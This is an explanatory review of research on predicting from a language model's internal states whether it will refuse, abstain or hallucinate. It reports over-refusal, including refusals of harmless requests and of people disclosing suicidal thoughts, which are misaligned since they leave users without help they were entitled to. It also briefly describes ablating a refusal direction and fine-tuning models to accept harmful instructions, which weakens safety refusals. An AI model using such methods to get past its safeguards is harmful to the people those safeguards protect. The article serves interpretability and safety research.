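# Predicting from internal states whether a language model will refuse or abstain

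## What is predicted, and how a predictor is built

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes declines to give what a user asks for. A refusal, or safety refusal, is declining because the request looks harmful or breaks a policy. An abstention is declining because the model lacks the knowledge or because no determinate answer exists. Many papers use "refusal" for both. When the model does answer, it may be wrong. A fluent wrong answer given as if it were known is usually called a hallucination, or in some papers a confabulation.

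A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of a reply. This produces many thousands of numbers, known as the model's internal states. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on these numbers to predict what the model will do. With an accurate prediction, a system could avoid generating a useless reply or send the question elsewhere before the model answers. A probe's accuracy depends a good deal on what it predicts and how its training examples were labelled.

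### One question, up to the last prompt position

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, an open 1.7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony. The winner was Rod Steiger, but the model confidently named another actor.

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, in this model a list of 2,048 numbers. The vectors then pass through 28 blocks, or layers. Each block contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on one token's vector at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. After layer $\ell$ the vector for one token is

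$$h^{(\ell)} = e + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right)$$

where $e$ is the token's starting vector, $a^{(k)}$ the output of attention in layer $k$, and $m^{(k)}$ the output of the feed-forward network there. This $h^{(\ell)}$ is the activation, or hidden state, at layer $\ell$.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final input token's vector can draw on the entire prompt. In a chat model, this last prompt position usually holds a formatting marker that opens the assistant's turn rather than a word of the question. Kazei stores the activations there at every depth, which gives 29 vectors per question, including the starting one. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of how emotional wording triggers over-refusal (refusing harmless requests as if they were harmful), also uses this position, training a separate probe on each layer to find where refusal and compliance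 are furthest apart. The choice of token is not fully settled. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, treat the token just before the reply as the decision state, but after a sweep for one intervention on Llama 3 8B, they chose the marker that ends the user's turn.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for each of the roughly 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then either takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or samples one at random according to the probabilities. When sampling, a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. The scores for the first token are the last thing the model computes before its reply begins, and a probe works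 on one of the vectors computed before them.

### Four targets that look like one

Qwen3-1.7B does not refuse the Oscar question, and it does not abstain, since it names an actor. The question is answerable because the winner is on the public record, but the model's answer is incorrect. A more cautious model might reply that it does not know, which would change the abstention label to yes without changing the answerability label. Answerability depends only on the question and the information available, while refusal, abstention and correctness also depend on the particular model and its settings.

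Papers conflate these targets because the labels usually agree. Models refuse most harmful prompts, so a probe trained to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones can appear to predict refusal. Joad and colleagues sort their test prompts into four pools, according to whether a prompt warrants refusal and whether the model refused it. Harmful prompts that the model refused and benign prompts that it answered can't show whether a probe predicts harm or refusal, because the two labels match. That evidence has to come from harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, which can be common. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused only 62.7% of the harmful prompts in their evaluation set, so using "harmful" as a stand-in for "refused" would have mislabelled more than a third of them.

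Abstention differs from error just as clearly. Of the 784 factual questions in Kazei's benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and it abstained on 147. A probe for "not correct" would therefore train on 549 positive cases, nearly three quarters of them hallucinations. Abstention is also distinct from unanswerability. *Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) accidentally created some unanswerable prompts by taking instructions from a public dataset without the accompanying text, leaving requests such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below. No model can fulfill that request, but whether it says so or invents a sentence depends on the model.

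Correctness is also hard to label when the model declines, because the answer it would have given is not observed. To address this, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) draws five extra samples per question. For some questions on which the model first abstained, at least one of these samples contains a correct answer.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the main survey of the field, defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query", whatever the reason. In its scheme, a system scores how answerable the query $x$ is, $a(x)$, how confident the model is in its response $y$, $c(x,y)$, and how well the query and response fit human values. Each score runs from 0 to 1. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise, a rule chosen by the designer combines the scores into a partial abstention. The scheme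 specifies when a system *should* abstain, whereas predicting when a model *will* abstain requires observations of its behaviour. The confidence term also takes the finished response as an input, so a probe at the last prompt position has to estimate it before there is a response.

Wen and colleagues list five ways a model can express abstention: it says that it cannot assist, disputes the query, presents several views without choosing one, answers cautiously with a disclaimer, or withholds a concrete answer because it lacks knowledge or certainty. Responses with a disclaimer are harder to label because they still contain an answer.

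### Where the labels come from

The simplest method counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". On replies to dangerous requests, lists of such phrases rarely flag a reply that isn't a refusal, but they miss many refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, checked one list against human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. Of the replies the list flagged, 93.0% were refusals (its precision), but it found only 56.4% of all refusals (its recall), mostly because models also refuse indirectly.

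Matching responses against a list of refusal openers works poorly on ordinary text. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) labelled all 4.2 million examples of OpenOrca, a general training corpus, for whether the response delivers what the request wanted. Against their labels, a widely reused list had a precision of 12.6% and a recall of 6.3%. Some good answers contain "I cannot", and many responses that withhold an answer state that the passage does not contain one. The list's makers built it to score attacks on safety training, where replies are short and formulaic, so the low scores are partly due to using it on a different kind of text.

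A judge model, a second language model that reads the reply and assigns a label, handles indirect wording better, but its labels are inconsistent. Glass and Miron ran their judge over the corpus five times. Each run flagged about 3% of the examples as not fulfilling the request, but only 1.28% were flagged in all five, so more than half of the flags in any single run did not recur in every other run. A different judge with the same instructions agreed on just 19.5% of the unanimous cases that the two shared, mainly because it tended to count "the text does not support an answer" as a fulfilled request. More runs will not resolve this disagreement, because the two judges apply different definitions of the boundary between abstaining and answering.

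Judges of correctness have biases too. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which trains hallucination detectors on a judge's labels, compared the judge with human annotators on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The two agreed on 95.3% of the answers, but the judge marked 8.5% of the correct answers as wrong, typically the hedged or incomplete ones. A probe trained on such labels could partly learn to detect hedging, which is similar to abstention.

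Researchers must also choose how many replies to label per prompt. One greedy reply gives a definite label but doesn't show how likely the model was to respond differently. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) at least once in the 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the label from all the runs 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0. Greedy decoding should give the same reply every time, but 5–12% of prompts still changed label, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences on graphics chips and noise in the judge. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For prompts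 like those, a probe can predict the probability of refusal but not whether a particular sampled reply will be a refusal.

Sampling several responses per prompt shows how much they vary, but it also introduces a bias when the labels record correctness. If the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ on each draw, five draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^5$, which Sadeghi and Becker calculate as 0.77 for $p = 0.05$ and 0.44 for $p = 0.15$. So some questions that the model can sometimes answer are labeled as ones it cannot.

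### Three ways to draw a direction

Most probes in this literature use a single vector $w$, a direction in activation space, and differ in how they choose it. The probe's score is the dot product $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the model's activation. If the score is above some threshold, the probe predicts that the model will decline.

The simplest takes the average activation $\mu_1$ over prompts that the model declined and the average $\mu_0$ over prompts that it answered, and subtracts:

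$$w_{\text{mean}} = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

This difference in means ignores how widely the prompts scatter around their averages. Logistic regression uses every example. It models the probability of declining as

$$P(\text{decline} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and searches for the $w$ and $b$ that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The Fisher direction has a closed formula again, but it corrects for the scatter:

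$$w_{\text{Fisher}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-group covariance, a table of how much each coordinate varies inside a group and how the coordinates vary together. If both groups follow bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance, no other score separates them better, and logistic regression finds the same direction given enough data.

The difference in means and the Fisher direction can disagree even in two dimensions. Suppose the first coordinate averages 1 for declined prompts and 0 for answered ones, while the second averages 0 in both groups. Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because both rise with the length of the question. The difference in means is $(1, 0)$, which gives the second coordinate no weight. The Fisher direction is proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. It gives the second coordinate a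 large negative weight, even though the groups have the same average there, because subtracting it cancels the effect of length on the first. The two directions are 39 degrees apart. If both groups are normally distributed, a random declined prompt scores higher than a random answered one 76% of the time on the difference in means and 88% of the time on the Fisher direction.

Activations have thousands of coordinates, and researchers often have only a few hundred labelled prompts, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal. A small $\lambda$ keeps most of the correction for scatter, and as $\lambda$ grows the direction approaches the difference in means. Kazei instead compresses each activation to 16 numbers before fitting a logistic regression, and tests every probe on held-out questions. In the top layer of Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's direction is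 63 degrees from the difference in means.

With so many coordinates, many different vectors fit the training labels almost perfectly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a logistic-regression probe trained to tell true statements from false ones. Its training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 regardless of the penalty on large weights, but the features it relied on changed with the penalty. High accuracy therefore does not show which features a probe uses.

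### Steering as a test

A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the outcome, but not that the model uses it. The usual test for that is steering, in which the experimenter adds the direction $r$, scaled to length 1, to the activations during a run and checks whether the replies change. The modified activations are $h' = h + \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ablation instead removes the activations' component along the direction, giving $h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r$.

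The two-dimensional example also shows why the direction that best predicts declining can be a poor one for steering the model. Suppose declining depends only on the first coordinate. A shift of length 1 along the difference in means changes that coordinate by 1. A shift of the same length along the Fisher direction changes it by only 0.78 and changes the second coordinate by −0.62. The Fisher direction includes the second coordinate to reduce noise in the measurement, but changing that coordinate has no effect on declining and may disrupt whatever else the model uses it for.

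In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found this pattern with true and false statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions learned from sentences about cities, pushing along the difference in means moved the model 77% of the way to treating false statements as true. Pushing along the logistic-regression direction moved it only 13% of the way, although both probes classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 58% and 55%, so the size of the gap varies a good deal between models. Sadeghi and Becker report the same split between predicting and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three newer models.

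Steering results also need care, because any large enough change to the activations alters what a model writes. Random directions of the same length serve as a control, and in Kazei's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B they did not change behaviour at moderate strengths. Adding the probe's own direction, at about nine tenths of the activation's length, made 97% of previously wrong answers open with words typical of an abstention. Only 30% became actual abstentions, while the rest opened with a phrase like "As of" and then gave an answer. Forcing the reply to start with the opening words, without changing the activations, produced abstentions at the same rate of about one in three, so the direction controlled only how the reply opened.

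### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure of a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (such as a prompt the model declined) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The measure needs no threshold and does not depend on how common declining is.

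Plain accuracy depends on how common each class is. In Kazei's benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B hallucinated on 73.2% of the 549 questions it failed to answer correctly, so always predicting a hallucination would be right 73.2% of the time. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging sensitivity, the share of positive cases labeled positive, and specificity, the share of negative cases labeled negative. Always predicting a hallucination then scores 50%. Kazei's probe for telling abstentions from hallucinations reached a balanced accuracy of 0.874 and an AUROC of 0.944.

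Neither figure gives the odds that a particular alarm is right. Take a service where the model refuses 2% of prompts, and a probe with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Out of 10,000 prompts the model refuses 200, and the probe catches 180 of them. It also raises an alarm on a tenth of the other 9,800, which is 980 false alarms. Only 180 of its 1,160 alarms are right, or about 15%. In general, with sensitivity $s$, specificity $t$ and a share $\pi$ of positive cases,

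$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-t)(1-\pi)}$$

For half the alarms to be right at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to about 98.2%.

Glass and Miron met this problem when detecting refusals in finished responses. WildGuard, a published refusal classifier, caught 96.8% of the examples that their judge had unanimously marked as unfulfilled, and by their figures it wrongly flagged only about 5% of the fulfilled ones. But because unfulfilled requests made up just 1.28% of the corpus, its precision was 19.5%. A program that marked every example as fulfilled would have scored 98.7% accuracy. Studies of refusal often test on balanced sets; the main test set of Joad and colleagues holds 50 prompts from each of their four pools. Balanced sets are sensible for studying a mechanism, but accuracy on them is a poor guide to how often an alarm would be right in use.

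### The rival that needs no probe

Any probe should be compared with the model's own scores for the first token of its reply, since refusals tend to begin the same way. *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and analysing dialogue systems, includes a small demonstration on Llama 3 8B. On harmful requests, the model gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token, while on harmless ones the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26. Kainan and Zychlinski describe an earlier "refusal metric" that adds up the probabilities of a hand-written list of typical refusal openers.

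Kainan and Zychlinski record the log-probabilities of all possible first tokens instead of using the list, and give each new prompt the majority label of its three nearest neighbours among labelled examples. On about 3,000 chats, the F1 score for refusals (a combined measure of precision and recall) was at least 0.997 for three small open models. The method also works through commercial interfaces that return only the top 20 tokens, where outsiders cannot train a probe. F1 was 0.987 for GPT-4o and 0.995 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

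Those results somewhat overstate how well the method works. The refusal class consisted of prompts labelled as refusals because they came from a collection of blatantly harmful requests, and the ordinary class consisted of everyday instructions. The test therefore had few of the borderline cases on which a forecast would be useful. The instructions with missing text, which the dataset counts as ordinary chats, landed close to the refusals, so the first token does not cleanly separate declining because a request is harmful from declining because context is missing. For models that reason at length before replying, Kainan and Zychlinski had to insert an empty reasoning phase to obtain the reply's first token.

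The opening can also be ambiguous, since a response that begins with "I" may or may not be a refusal. In the refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traces in Qwen2.5-7B, "sorry" is the third token and "cannot", or an equivalent, is the seventh. Habibi and colleagues measured refusal in Llama-3.2-3B by the log-probability of the opening "I can't", and found that this value was very low even on prompts that the model refused. For abstention and correctness, which may have no stock opening, Sadeghi and Becker use the entropy of the first-token probabilities, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, which is low when one token dominates and high when the probability is spread over many.

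A probe in the top layers is very similar to a predictor that uses the first-token scores, because one rescaling and one matrix multiplication turn the final activation into those scores. Kazei applied the same output step to the probe's direction, and the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". Qwen3-1.7B nearly always begins its abstentions with "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe had largely learned to detect that opening. To show that a probe predicts better than the first-token scores, it has to be more accurate on the same prompts. To attribute its accuracy to the activations, it also has to outperform a prompt-text baseline, a classifier given only the words of the question.

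## Forecasting safety refusals

Interest in forecasting refusals grew out of an experiment on controlling them. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every template token after the instruction. From these candidate directions, they picked the one that controlled refusal best on another 64 prompts while changing the model's other behaviour least. Adding it to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous. Removing such a direction made refusals much rarer in this study and several later ones, so these directions seem to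 help cause refusals rather than only correlate with them.

Arditi and colleagues chose the direction for its effect on behaviour, not for how accurately it predicts refusal. They also labelled prompts by harmfulness rather than by whether the model refused. Because the 13 models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and few of the harmless ones, the direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal.

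*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later used a gradient-based search instead of averages and found several independent directions that produce refusal, rather than just one. It also found cones, regions spanned by several directions, where mixtures of those directions produce refusal too. It found that directions at right angles are not necessarily independent, because pushing along one can still change how the model responds to another.

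Evidence is mixed on whether models represent refusal the same way across subject areas. Tucker and Leon (2026), in *Domain-Specificity of Refusal Representations in Large Language Models*, extracted a refusal direction for each of several knowledge domains and concluded that the domains share a single direction. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, cite contrary work in which directions from different kinds of prompt diverged substantially across 36 categories. If refusals do differ by subject, a probe trained on one kind of refusal could miss another, even if it scores well on its own test set.

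### How early refusal becomes readable

In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) studied three models, training a separate logistic-regression probe on the activations at the last prompt position after each block. They took harmful requests from five public collections and harmless ones from a set of everyday instructions. They then had a language model rewrite pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, each in the other's style, so that a probe could not rely on style alone. They kept similar prompts together when splitting the roughly 10,000 prompts into training and test sets, which limits how much a probe can gain by recognising near-copies.

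Accuracy of the probes on about 1,500 test prompts, half of them harmful:

| Read after | Llama-3.2-3B (28 blocks) | Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B (36 blocks) | Qwen-3.6-27B (64 blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 88.9% | 89.0% | 88.2% |
| Block 4 | 95.4% | 90.2% | 93.8% |
| Block 10 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| Block 17 | 98.8% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Block 28 | 98.3% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Last block | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.8% |

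The probes first reach 99% at block 10 in the Llama model, block 17 in Qwen3Guard and block 21 in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen, which is between a third and a half of the way through each model. After that the curves are flat. Half a percentage point is seven or eight test prompts, so the small differences among later blocks mean little. Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network raised scores by a few points in some early blocks but hardly at all by mid-depth, so a single direction is enough to read the label there.

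The weak part is the label, which again records whether a prompt is harmful rather than whether the model refuses it. Collu and colleagues filtered out harmful prompts that a safety-trained model answered, but they acknowledge that one model may answer what another refuses. Llama-3.2-3B failed to refuse many of Habibi and colleagues' harmful prompts, so a probe could match 99% of the labels and still often be wrong about whether the model refuses. Qwen3Guard is an odder case because Alibaba built it to classify content as safe or unsafe, not to act as a chat assistant.

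The 89% after one block also calls for caution. By then the final token has gathered information from the rest of the prompt only once, so the probe may be detecting little more than individual words like "poison". The rise from 89% to 99% is better evidence that the network computes something about the request as a whole, though that could be either harmfulness or a coming refusal.

### Harmful, or about to be refused

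In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal. A chat template adds a few formatting tokens after the user's last word. When Zhao and colleagues deleted these tokens, models refused far fewer harmful requests. This suggested that refusal forms while the model processes the template tokens, after it has processed the request. The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the prompt.

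At each position, Zhao and colleagues located one cluster of harmful prompts that the model refused and another of harmless prompts that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the exceptions, meaning harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the answered harmful prompts were closer to the harmful cluster, and the refused harmless prompts were closer to the harmless cluster. At the last prompt position this pattern reversed, so prompts were grouped by whether the model refused them.

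The difference in means at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is about 0.1, so the two directions are nearly perpendicular, at about 84 degrees apart.

A low cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions does not prove that they have different functions, and adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which harmfulness and refusal should have opposite effects on the reply. After each request, they asked whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the normal answer is "Certainly",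 and adding the refusal direction changed it to "No".

A reader of the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal to answer it. The authors agreed that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by making words that express refusal more likely. The bomb example fits that reading, because adding a direction that carried a judgement of harm should have strengthened the "Certainly". The test is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline. Kazei's abstention direction raises a similar doubt, because it mostly controlled the opening words of a reply.

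*HARC* (2026) again found separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, and proposed a fine-tuning method that couples them so that the model refuses more reliably when it recognises harm.

For forecasting, the position of the probe matters as much as its method. A probe at the end of the instruction may mostly measure harmfulness, which can differ sharply from whether the model will refuse. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harmfulness representation barely changed. A harmfulness probe on such a model would keep forecasting refusals that no longer happen. The same stability makes the representation useful for flagging dangerous requests that the model is going to answer. Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, compares a request with the harmful and harmless clusters. On Qwen2 it reached 75% accuracy on harmful requests that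 use persuasion techniques, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained for the task.

### Over-refusal

Harmless requests that a model refuses are a hard test for any refusal forecast, because a probe that has learned only harmfulness should miss them. Zhao and colleagues report that the model's internal states on these prompts resemble those on justifiably refused prompts at the last prompt position but not earlier, so a probe at that position should be able to detect them.

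Maskey and colleagues found less resemblance between justified refusals and over-refusals. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary language tasks, some with alarming content, such as judging the sentiment of a question about how to kill someone. Refusing that task is an over-refusal, because the user wants only a sentiment label. They computed one direction from answered prompts to justified refusals and another from answered prompts to over-refusals. At layer 17, the cosine between the two directions was 0.41, which corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees.

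In the middle layers, the activations grouped mainly by task. Maskey and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points are close to their own group and far from others. Grouping by task peaked at 0.45, in layer 12, while grouping refused and answered prompts within a task peaked at only 0.17, in a later layer. An over-refused translation request lay among the other translation requests, close to the ones the model answered. The over-refusals also varied along more dimensions than the justified refusals, which makes them harder to summarise with one vector.

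The samples were small, with 48 over-refusals, 75 justified refusals and 157 answered prompts. All 48 over-refusals came from sentiment analysis and translation, while the answered prompts came from other tasks as well. Part of the averaged over-refusal direction may therefore just reflect the difference between tasks. A probe separated over-refusals from justified refusals almost perfectly from the first layer, but Maskey and colleagues warn that it may have picked up differences in wording, since the two groups came from different sources.

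The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Zhao and colleagues tested which of two clusters a prompt is closer to, and a modest shift towards refusal can determine that. Maskey and colleagues looked at the overall layout of the activations, which can depend mostly on the task even if refusal has its own readable direction. Given the cosine of 0.41, a direction learned from harmful requests should carry some information about over-refusals, but measuring how much would require a direct test.

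### Refusals of people who disclose suicidal thoughts

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on refusals to engage with people who write about wanting to die. These people are usually expressing distress, not asking for instructions, and a refusal can harm them by leaving them without support. The researchers gave eight models 1,504 posts from a Reddit support community, 1,500 from the self-harm detection dataset SH-Detection, and 243 from X. They also recorded activations from six models with open weights.

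A judge model classified the replies. It counted as refusals those that explicitly declined, only referred the person elsewhere, or offered generic sympathy that ignored what the person had written. A reply that engaged with the post and also gave a hotline number did not count as a refusal.

To build the refusal direction, Goel and colleagues took the difference in means between 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions at the last prompt position, having first removed every instruction that mentioned suicide or self-harm. They fixed the layer in advance at the middle of each model. No post from the three datasets influenced the direction or the layer, so the scores measure transfer to a new kind of prompt. On held-out harmful and harmless instructions the direction's AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00. On the posts, it had to separate the ones that each model refused from the ones that it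 engaged with:

| Model | Refusals | AUROC for refusal of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21–28% of posts, depending on dataset | 0.73–0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10–19% of posts | 0.88–0.93 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24 posts in SH-Detection | 0.90 (0.94 for explicit refusals only) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22 Reddit posts; 20 in SH-Detection | 0.83 on Reddit; 0.49 on SH-Detection |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | at most 15 in any dataset | too few to score |
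| Qwen3.5-9B | at most 8 in any dataset | too few to score |

For three of the models, this is good evidence that a direction learned from requests for harmful help also predicts when they will refuse people seeking support. Every post concerns self-harm or suicidal thoughts, so the probe cannot succeed just by detecting the topic. However, the posts differ in wording and severity, and a text-only classifier might pick up some of the same differences.

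The probe clearly fails for gpt-oss-20b on one dataset. With only 20 refusals, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.065, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.62, still far below the values for the other models. Only 12 of the 20 refusals were explicit. The model is designed to reason before it replies, so the decision may form after the position that the probe reads, though Goel and colleagues did not test this.

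If a model rarely refuses, even a predictor with an AUROC of 0.90 would raise mostly false alarms. Gemma-3-27B refused 24 of 1,500 posts, or 1.6%. Suppose the scores of refused and engaged posts follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 80% of the refusals would then also flag about 17% of the other posts, and about one flagged post in fourteen would be a refusal.

Instructing the models to follow a response protocol written with clinicians reduced refusals in those that refused most. It also lowered their projections onto the refusal direction, by roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations in Phi-4-mini and 0.9 to 2.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. But a model that is predicted to engage may still give a bad reply. When the prompt merely listed the suicide-related themes in a Reddit post, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies that a second judge flagged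 as risky rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. The clinicians' protocol reduced both refusals and flagged replies.

### SafeSwitch: acting on the forecast

Most of these studies only read the signal, but *SafeSwitch* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also uses it to change the model's behavior. The system forecasts whether the model is about to produce a harmful reply and, if so, switches on a component that makes it refuse.

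A harmful reply requires both a harmful request and a model that goes along with it. In two-dimensional plots of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, Han and colleagues saw that the boundary between safe and unsafe requests was nearly perpendicular to the boundary between refused and answered ones, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues. They therefore trained two probes and multiplied their outputs:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = p_{\text{harmful request}} \times p_{\text{compliance}}$$

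The system intervenes when the probability that a request is harmful, multiplied by the probability that the model will comply, exceeds 0.5. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the product is 0.18 and the system does nothing, since the model will probably refuse on its own. If the probability of compliance is 0.8 instead, the product is 0.72 and the system intervenes.

The training data combined SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests in 45 categories, with harmless rewrites of those requests and some reading-comprehension questions. A judge model assigned the compliance label from each model's actual reply, so the target is closer to a real refusal forecast than the labels of Collu and colleagues. The scores are also lower. Before the model produced any reply tokens, the combined probes passed an F1 of 85% only in the last few layers of Llama-3.1-8B, though they still beat a single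 probe for unsafe replies by at least 4 points.

The compliance probe improved after the model had written a few tokens, because the opening of a reply is a good indication of the rest, but the harmful-request probe got worse. Han and colleagues therefore measured harmfulness before the reply and compliance after three tokens, which gave an F1 above 87% on all four models they tested. This loses some of the advantage of a forecast, since the reply has already begun.

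The computing cost is small. Each probe has under a million parameters. The refusal component is a second copy of the output matrix that turns final activations into token scores, fine-tuned on refusals that explain their reasons. It amounts to less than 6% of the model's parameters, and the rest of the network stays as it was, so the system can reuse the activations it has already computed. The larger cost is in harmless requests. The table compares each model without and with SafeSwitch on SORRY-Bench, on XSTest (harmless prompts that look harmful) and on Alpaca-eval (ordinary instructions, scored by how often a judge prefers the reply to GPT-4's):

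| Model | Harmful requests answered | XSTest prompts answered | Alpaca-eval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% → 6.6% | 73.5% → 62.5% | 32.6% → 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% → 11.1% | 70.5% → 61.5% | 37.9% → 34.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8% → 9.0% | 74.0% → 54.0% | 28.6% → 27.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9% → 7.6% | 79.0% → 55.5% | 37.7% → 32.2% |

The forecast is useful because keeping the refusal component always on makes the model less helpful. With it always on, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 2.3% of the harmful requests, but it also answered only 36.5% of the XSTest prompts, and its win rate fell to 17.2%. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, SafeSwitch changed the scores by at most 0.05 points.

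The SORRY-Bench figures are somewhat inflated because both the probes and the refusal component were trained on data from that benchmark. When Han and colleagues trained Llama's refusal component only on a different benchmark, TrustLLM, the system let through 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests instead of 6.6%. The probes in that test were still trained on SORRY-Bench data.

False alarms account for much of the loss on harmless prompts. Averaged over the four models, the probes wrongly predicted a harmful reply on 21.4% of the XSTest prompts and 9.7% of the ordinary instructions in Alpaca-eval. They made this mistake on questions about killing a mosquito and bombing an enemy base in a video game. Models already over-refuse much the same requests without SafeSwitch, so adding it can make the problem worse.

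## How a model settles between answering and saying it does not know

A harmful request can usually be recognized from its wording, but the wording of "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" doesn't show whether a model knows the date. To abstain when it should, a model needs some internal estimate of what it knows, which could be based on whether the name in the question is familiar.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

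Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such an estimate in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and had the base model, the version before chat training, complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the names in between.

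They read the activation at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j(h)\, d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j(h)$ is the feature's strength. On any given token, almost every feature has strength zero. The dictionary is trained on general text, with no labels for known and unknown names.

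For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues compared how often it was active on known and on unknown names. They ranked the features by their worst result across the four categories, so a feature that was active only on famous athletes would rank low. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. One was active on LeBron James and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine".

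These features are decent classifiers, but no better than an ordinary probe. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.874 for the familiar-name feature and 0.745 for the unfamiliar-name feature on 800 held-out names. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino) reports an AUROC of 0.814 for a similar feature in the larger Qwen3.6-27B. A logistic-regression probe on that model scored 0.887, but the difference is within the margin of error.

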